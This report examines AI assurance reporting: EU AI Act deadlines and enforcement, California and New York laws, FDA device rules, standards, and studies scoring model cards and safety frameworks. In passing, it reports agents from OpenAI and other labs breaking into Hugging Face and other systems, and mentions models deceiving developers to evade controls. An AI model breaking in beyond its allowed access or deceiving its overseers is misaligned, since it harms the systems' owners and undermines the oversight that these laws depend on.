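Under Article 72, the provider must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can fit their monitoring to their products, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans. Smaller companies may use a simplified Annex IV form, which certification bodies must accept.

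Under Article 73, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Medical devices are an exception. If the invented model missed a patient who then died, the company would report the death under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. It would use Article 73 only for a breach of fundamental rights, for example if the model discriminated against a group of patients.

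### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. This table combines the amended dates with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
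| Framework, model report and incident reports for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 | The same |
| Technical documentation for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but probably without effect yet |

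The amendments postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not the monitoring and reporting duties in the last row (Articles 72 and 73). Those duties therefore seem to apply to no systems until December 2027.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies would otherwise have had to comply before they had the technical standards explaining how to do so.

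Older systems also get a long grace period. A company that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, the maker of the invented model could sell version 3.1 to one hospital in July 2028 and to fifty more in 2029. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid large improvements. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the grace period would end then if the hospital were a public authority.

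### Reports on general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way.

The code's Model Documentation Form includes the model's size, design, training data, computing power and energy use. Each item is marked for the AI Office, for national authorities or for businesses that build on the model. Those businesses get their items by default, and the authorities get theirs on request.

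The Safety and Security Model Report covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It is the closest legal counterpart to Anthropic's risk reports. The developer must describe the model and its safeguards, give the results of its evaluations, and explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also include available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months.

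A separate document, the Safety and Security Framework, sets out how the developer handles risk in general. According to the European Commission's study of that part of the code, it must describe how the developer divides the four risk responsibilities described earlier. The AI Office can therefore compare what a company promised with what it did for a particular model. The public sees summaries at most, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

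### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

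Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* identifies the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as the company's framework for SB 53. It covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and also covers automated research, which the compliance framework does not list. California can therefore hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but probably not to the regular risk reports promised in the policy.

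SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule could be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic later corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons because its filters had been off. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to give the rating without checking the contractor platforms.

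The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The EU code specifically includes serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days to report one.

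The public cannot see the incident reports or the summaries of internal risk that California receives. The state's first anonymised annual report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not filed anything under it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The main differences from California's law are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with staff assigned to read the reports.

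### Medical devices in the United States

An American company with a product like the invented hospital model may need the FDA's authorization before selling it. The evidence the company must provide depends on the regulatory route. For many devices, it only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is easier than showing that the product helps patients. A new type of moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need the most evidence.

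In April 2024, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The decision also set special controls, which later products of the same type must meet. By contrast, Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA's interpretation of this exemption largely determines whether it sees any evidence for such software.

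Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer has 30 days to report most deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, or five working days if it needs to act quickly to prevent serious harm. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused. These rules work best when staff can see that the device was at fault, such as when a monitor catches fire. If a patient dies after a model misses their deterioration, staff may attribute the death to the illness.

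The FDA lists drift detection, logging and incident response among the things to consider over an AI product's life, but the list does not require companies to file regular performance figures. A slow decline in performance may therefore never appear in an incident report. A change control plan can require a company to test planned updates, but it does not require the company to check an unchanged version for drift.

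### What standards add

Laws often leave technical detail to standards. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a provider complies with a requirement if it has followed a harmonised standard. A standard has this status if European standards bodies wrote it at the Commission's request and the Commission has published its reference. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard mentioned earlier, is not a harmonised standard. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits.

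Anthropic has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and counts it as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That is a fair claim about its procedures, but the certificate does not support any conclusion about a particular model, for three reasons:

- The certifier checks whether the company has a process and follows it. The standard might lead the maker of the invented model to measure its detection rate, but it does not require 80 per cent.
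- The certifier examines a sample of the company's work, which may not include the model that a customer wants to buy.
- A certificate usually lasts three years, with a lighter check each year. A developer that released a model every two months would release 18 in that time.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with buying a car. Good manufacturing practices are a reason to expect a safe car, but buyers also rely on tests the car itself must pass.

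The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and has no official certificate. It divides the work into four parts: setting up responsibilities (govern), working out where and how the organisation will use a system (map), measuring the risks (measure) and acting on them (manage). The framework is useful as a shared vocabulary, and some laws give it legal weight. In Texas, for example, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it also substantially follows NIST's guidance or another recognised framework. But NIST lets each organisation decide what performance is acceptable, so a statement that an organisation follows the framework, like an ISO certificate, is not a finding about a model.

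### What authorities have done so far

For general-purpose models, the AI Office can request documents, then evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, then require changes, and finally restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

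The Office is known to have used only the first of these powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also puts the number in the dozens.

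Mätzler adds that providers of the most capable models got extra questions and that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the amended Act lets a company decline to answer a simple request but requires it to answer a formal decision. The Office can fine a company for a false answer to either. If the title means the same for models, companies did not yet have to answer the first letters.

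The EU AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. This is the clearest known case of a regulator reading developers' published accounts and deciding it needed more information. The Commission has not published the companies' replies.

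Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports their doubts and notes that Google has disclosed a similar case. The Act's text supports both sides. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that come from development. The exclusion would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale, and The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was the company's flagship, Sol. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of that break-in under the Act, which suggests the company thought the Act might apply.

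In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall, fine or completed evaluation by the AI Office is publicly known.

The Office has even stronger powers over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It can enter and seal business premises and question staff. It can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, or about €1.4 million a day on an annual turnover of €10 billion. It can also make a company's promises binding, and reopen the case if they were based on misleading information.

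American authorities have a longer record, though mostly with older kinds of AI. Of 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA, 60 had been the subject of 182 recalls, according to a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*. Recalls often lead to a software correction rather than the removal of the device from hospitals. These recalls show that regulators can act on individual AI products when the law gives them a file on the product, requires problems to be reported and allows them to intervene.

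Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a settlement in September 2024, the company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination to support its claim. The attorney general used ordinary consumer protection law, so a state may not need an AI law to challenge a false performance claim.

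No company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness of holding a company to its own framework, since the company also chose the wording.

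### Public purchasing

A government can also demand reports as a customer. Under a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, federal agencies that buy language models should obtain documents such as model or system cards from the supplier. Once its postponed rules apply, the EU AI Act will go further for some high-risk uses by barring public authorities from using a system if its provider did not register it in the EU database as required.

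These rules ensure that a document exists, but an official can comply with them by filing a model card without reading it. There is no known public case of an agency rejecting an AI product because of an assurance report. A stronger approach would be to put the criteria in the contract. The invented hospital did this without any new law, by making payment depend on a repair and a retest.

### Bills before Congress

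One of several bills on advanced AI before the US Congress in December 2026 is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If a late report counted as a violation, a 30-day delay could cost $7.5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to correct a fault quickly, even when paying a single capped penalty may be cheaper than avoiding the fault.

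### Paperwork or an enforceable record?

Critics of reporting duties fear that companies will produce more documents without making their models safer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that companies can end up doing only the minimum the law requires, because they gain little by doing more. They also point out that disclosing a weakness gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue the developer information they can use against it, a risk the developer can avoid by saying little.

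This is a good argument against relying on voluntary reports, but a weaker one against compulsory reports, because an honest answer puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when every developer has to answer the same question. But companies can still answer vaguely, and a law like SB 53 may encourage them to. Suppose one developer promises to delay release if a model succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attempts at a dangerous task, and another promises to "take appropriate steps". A prosecutor could easily prove it if the first developer broke its promise, so the more careful developer takes the greater legal risk.

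*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. The AI Office could receive a complete report and still not learn that another reasonable choice would have reversed the conclusion. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices. Developers would have to disclose what they chose but would remain free to choose it. This would make reports easier to compare, although a regulator would still have to decide which choices were unacceptable.

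Supporters of reporting duties value them because they create an enforceable record. The AI Office can fine a company that misleads it, whereas exaggerating in a blog post may just lose the company some credibility. A filed report also records what the company claimed on a given date, which makes it harder for the company to change its account after an accident. Staff who know that the report is false can tell the authorities. When enforcement began, the AI Office opened secure channels for whistleblowers and complaints, as well as one for businesses that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

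The value of such a record depends on whether the authority has enough experts to check it. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Even so, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Under the July amendments, the Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, and can recover the cost of some investigations from companies that broke the rules.

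The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that a regulator with legal powers can ask for more than companies volunteer, but outsiders can't tell whether the answers made any model safer. The AI Office could make its next requests more useful by asking each developer what threshold it set before an important test, when it set that threshold, and what it would have done if the model had crossed it. Developers would then have to admit if they had set no threshold, and it would be easier to hold the others to theirs.

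## How complete and accurate published reports are

Few readers can demand more information than a developer chooses to publish, so most depend on the quality of the published reports. Researchers have scored thousands of these reports, mostly for completeness (whether a report covers a subject at all) and much less often for accuracy (whether its statements are true). A completeness score doesn't show whether a report is accurate, since a report with every section filled in may still give a wrong detection rate.

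### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43 per cent) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used software to identify the sections in each card by keyword.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
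|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few covered how well it worked or where it failed. The counts behind this overstate how much useful information the model cards contain, because a keyword search can't tell whether a section is useful. Liang and colleagues analysed the text and found results in only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections. That means about 4 per cent of all cards had an evaluation section with results, though some cards may have given results elsewhere. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come straight from the templates of automatic model-building tools.

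*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) is a more recent but much smaller survey, of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 per cent of them covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 per cent covered uses the model was not meant for, and only about 20 per cent covered how to interpret its behaviour. The two surveys' samples and scoring methods differ too much to show whether cards have improved since 2022.

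Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. For 16 of the models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent on average (interval 11 to 48 per cent), while the control group showed no significant change. For the other 26, which got their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by about 2 per cent, the same as in the control group.

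Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the control group too. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads. Even a clear increase would not be evidence that cards help people choose well, because a card that disclosed a serious fault should reduce downloads.

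### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, was published in December 2025 and scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers scored seven companies on reports the companies prepared for the index, and gathered information on the other six themselves.

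The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not judge how much this overlap had inflated their models' test scores.

The fall from 58 to 41 does not mean that companies became that much more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the indicators changed in 2025 for the first time. The list of companies changed too, and one newcomer, xAI, had one of the lowest scores. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

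Companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into participating. The total score is also a poor guide for a reader who cares mainly about safety, because disclosing how much water a training run used earns as much credit as disclosing who tested the model for risks. And because the index rewards disclosure, a company that publishes alarming test results can score as well as one that publishes reassuring ones.

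### Documentation for agents

Agents have less safety documentation than the models they run on. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no information for 17 per cent of all entries and for 56 per cent of the entries on safety (135 of 240). For 25 of the agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing.

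Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. But a model's system card does not cover the tools, permissions and memory that another company adds to make an agent. Only four agents had their own system cards, and all four agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. HubSpot says its agent platform has undergone penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

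Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents, so an empty entry does not show that a company did no testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

### Cards compared with standards and promises

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses *STREAM*, the reporting standard described earlier, to look more closely at individual tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports are from spring 2025, before the standard came out. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then settled disagreements with a third analyst's help and invited the companies to object.

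For each developer's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Seven criteria were not even partly met by any report. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Omitting those results is the most serious gap for assurance, which depends on criteria fixed beforehand. The three reports were among the most detailed at the time, so other developers probably did worse.

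In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Every company reported what its models could do, but even OpenAI got no credit for reporting limitations.

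The scores depend heavily on how the researchers interpreted vague promises. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce them. The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for protecting models from theft, but companies may have good security reasons to say little about that. A low score therefore shows a lack of public evidence rather than a broken promise, except on reporting, where companies had promised to publish.

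### Promises that change

A developer can also revise the commitments that outsiders use to judge its card. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. For each material change, it checked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

Eight of the revisions came with such an account. Those accounts did not disclose 252 of the 392 changes, or 64 per cent. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a change counts as disclosed whenever the account mentions its general subject. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them. Including its 88 changes would raise the 64 per cent to 71 per cent.

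Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to point out when they had weakened a commitment than when they had strengthened one. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that accelerate AI research, for instance, used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

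The direction of these findings is more reliable than the exact percentages. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the 64 per cent figure to 49 per cent. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks, including those on Anthropic's frameworks. Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and nobody else coded the changes independently.

California now requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU code requires a changelog. Zhu found no sign of improvement since. The stricter figure was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 per cent for the five completed since, though eight revisions are too few to judge the effect of a law. He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Until they do, an assessor should compare a card with the framework in force when the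 developer ran the tests. Otherwise, a developer that broke a promise and then removed it from the framework without saying so could appear to have kept all its promises.

### Length and timing

A long document can still be incomplete, because its length may come from repeated templates, disclaimers or poor descriptions of many tests. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face have longer model cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards. Disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not for production use, may protect the developer but do not describe when the model fails. They appeared in 89 per cent of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models.

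Zhu's results also suggest that the length of a developer's account matters less than its specific content. Across the eight revisions, the share of undisclosed changes had a correlation of −0.58 with the number of separate items in the account, but only −0.24 with the number of words. Eight cases are too few to establish this firmly, but it is plausible because a developer may write a long essay on why a policy changed without listing what changed.

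Long reports can also take more time than readers have. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 186-page August risk report takes more than six hours to read, and the busy approval committee in the earlier example had 36 minutes for each model. The share of a reader's questions that a report answers would be a more useful measure than its length. The invented hospital's committee would learn more from two pages with the model's version, threshold, error counts and known failures than from 200 pages of scores on medical exams.

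Even a good model card is of little use if it arrives late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Customers who adopted the model at launch had to decide without one. Researchers who check each card only once cannot detect such delays, so they should record when the developer released the model and when it published and changed the card.

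### Are the published results accurate?

To check accuracy, somebody has to repeat the test or examine the original records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can rarely do this from public information. It collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5 per cent of those results were published without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. It also compares 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders gave 17 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

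Only developers or only outsiders had published a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark. Several organisations had measured the same thing in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of them.

Chance probably explains only some of these differences. The invented model from earlier answered 83 of 100 questions correctly and varied slightly from run to run. Two testers using the same questions and settings would get scores for it more than five points apart less than one time in ten. Different settings are a more likely cause, but so few sources report them that readers can't tell which score to trust. Organisations may also be more likely to re-test results they already doubt, in which case disagreement would be less common among published results in general.

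A correct result can still mislead. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested that the new model was no better. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier version may have been unable to show the improvement. OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio had published its recommended method. The questions also differed slightly, so SecureBio's test was not an exact repetition of OpenAI's. Anyone who relied on the first comparison could still have underestimated how much the model's dangerous knowledge had grown.

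Missing context can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, outscoring human experts suggests a very different level of risk from outscoring an earlier model.

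The problems with the Epic sepsis model and Anthropic's corrected risk rating came to light because someone had a reason to look, so they don't show how often published claims are wrong. An independent body could estimate the error rate by choosing claims at random and repeating the tests with the developers' help. If 5 of 50 claims proved wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 4 to 21 per cent. Even this imprecise estimate would be far more informative than a count of filled-in sections.

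### Do better reports help readers?

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff from nine organisations. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to repeat a test. All the policy staff wanted to know who had reported a result, and had little time for technical details. The researchers therefore built two views of the same record. A technical reader sees a list of missing settings, while a policy reader sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

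The interviewees generally liked the tool, and one said it would save a huge amount of time, but they were giving their opinions to the people who had built it. The researchers did not test whether the tool helped interviewees understand the evidence better or make better decisions. They plan a systematic usability study.

Kim and colleagues write that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack evidence of usability or effectiveness, a weakness their own pilots shared. They call an approach usable if its intended users find it easy to use. Effectiveness is harder to show because the approach must cause its intended result, such as finding faults in a system.

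Some evidence suggests that giving companies scores can change what they publish. Wan and colleagues report that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 edition of the transparency index. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of an older index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The analysis drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given campaigners useful information. Neither result shows that the companies' products became safer.

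Researchers can't tell whether better-documented products are safer by comparing their known problems with those of poorly documented products. In the agent index, Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety subjects, but it was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. Popular products attract more people who look for faults, and open companies may disclose more of the faults they find, so a secretive company can look safer than it is.

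A trial could avoid this problem. If a supplier sold the invented hospital model to many hospitals, researchers could choose at random which received a full assurance report and which received only the supplier's brochure. If 60 patients a year came to serious harm at a typical hospital with only the brochure, and a full report reduced that by a fifth, the trial would need about 26 hospitals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that hospitals' figures typically vary by about a quarter for other reasons.

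Nobody can run such a trial for catastrophes because they are too rare. Researchers could still plant errors, as suggested earlier for committees, and measure which version of a risk report helps more boards find them.
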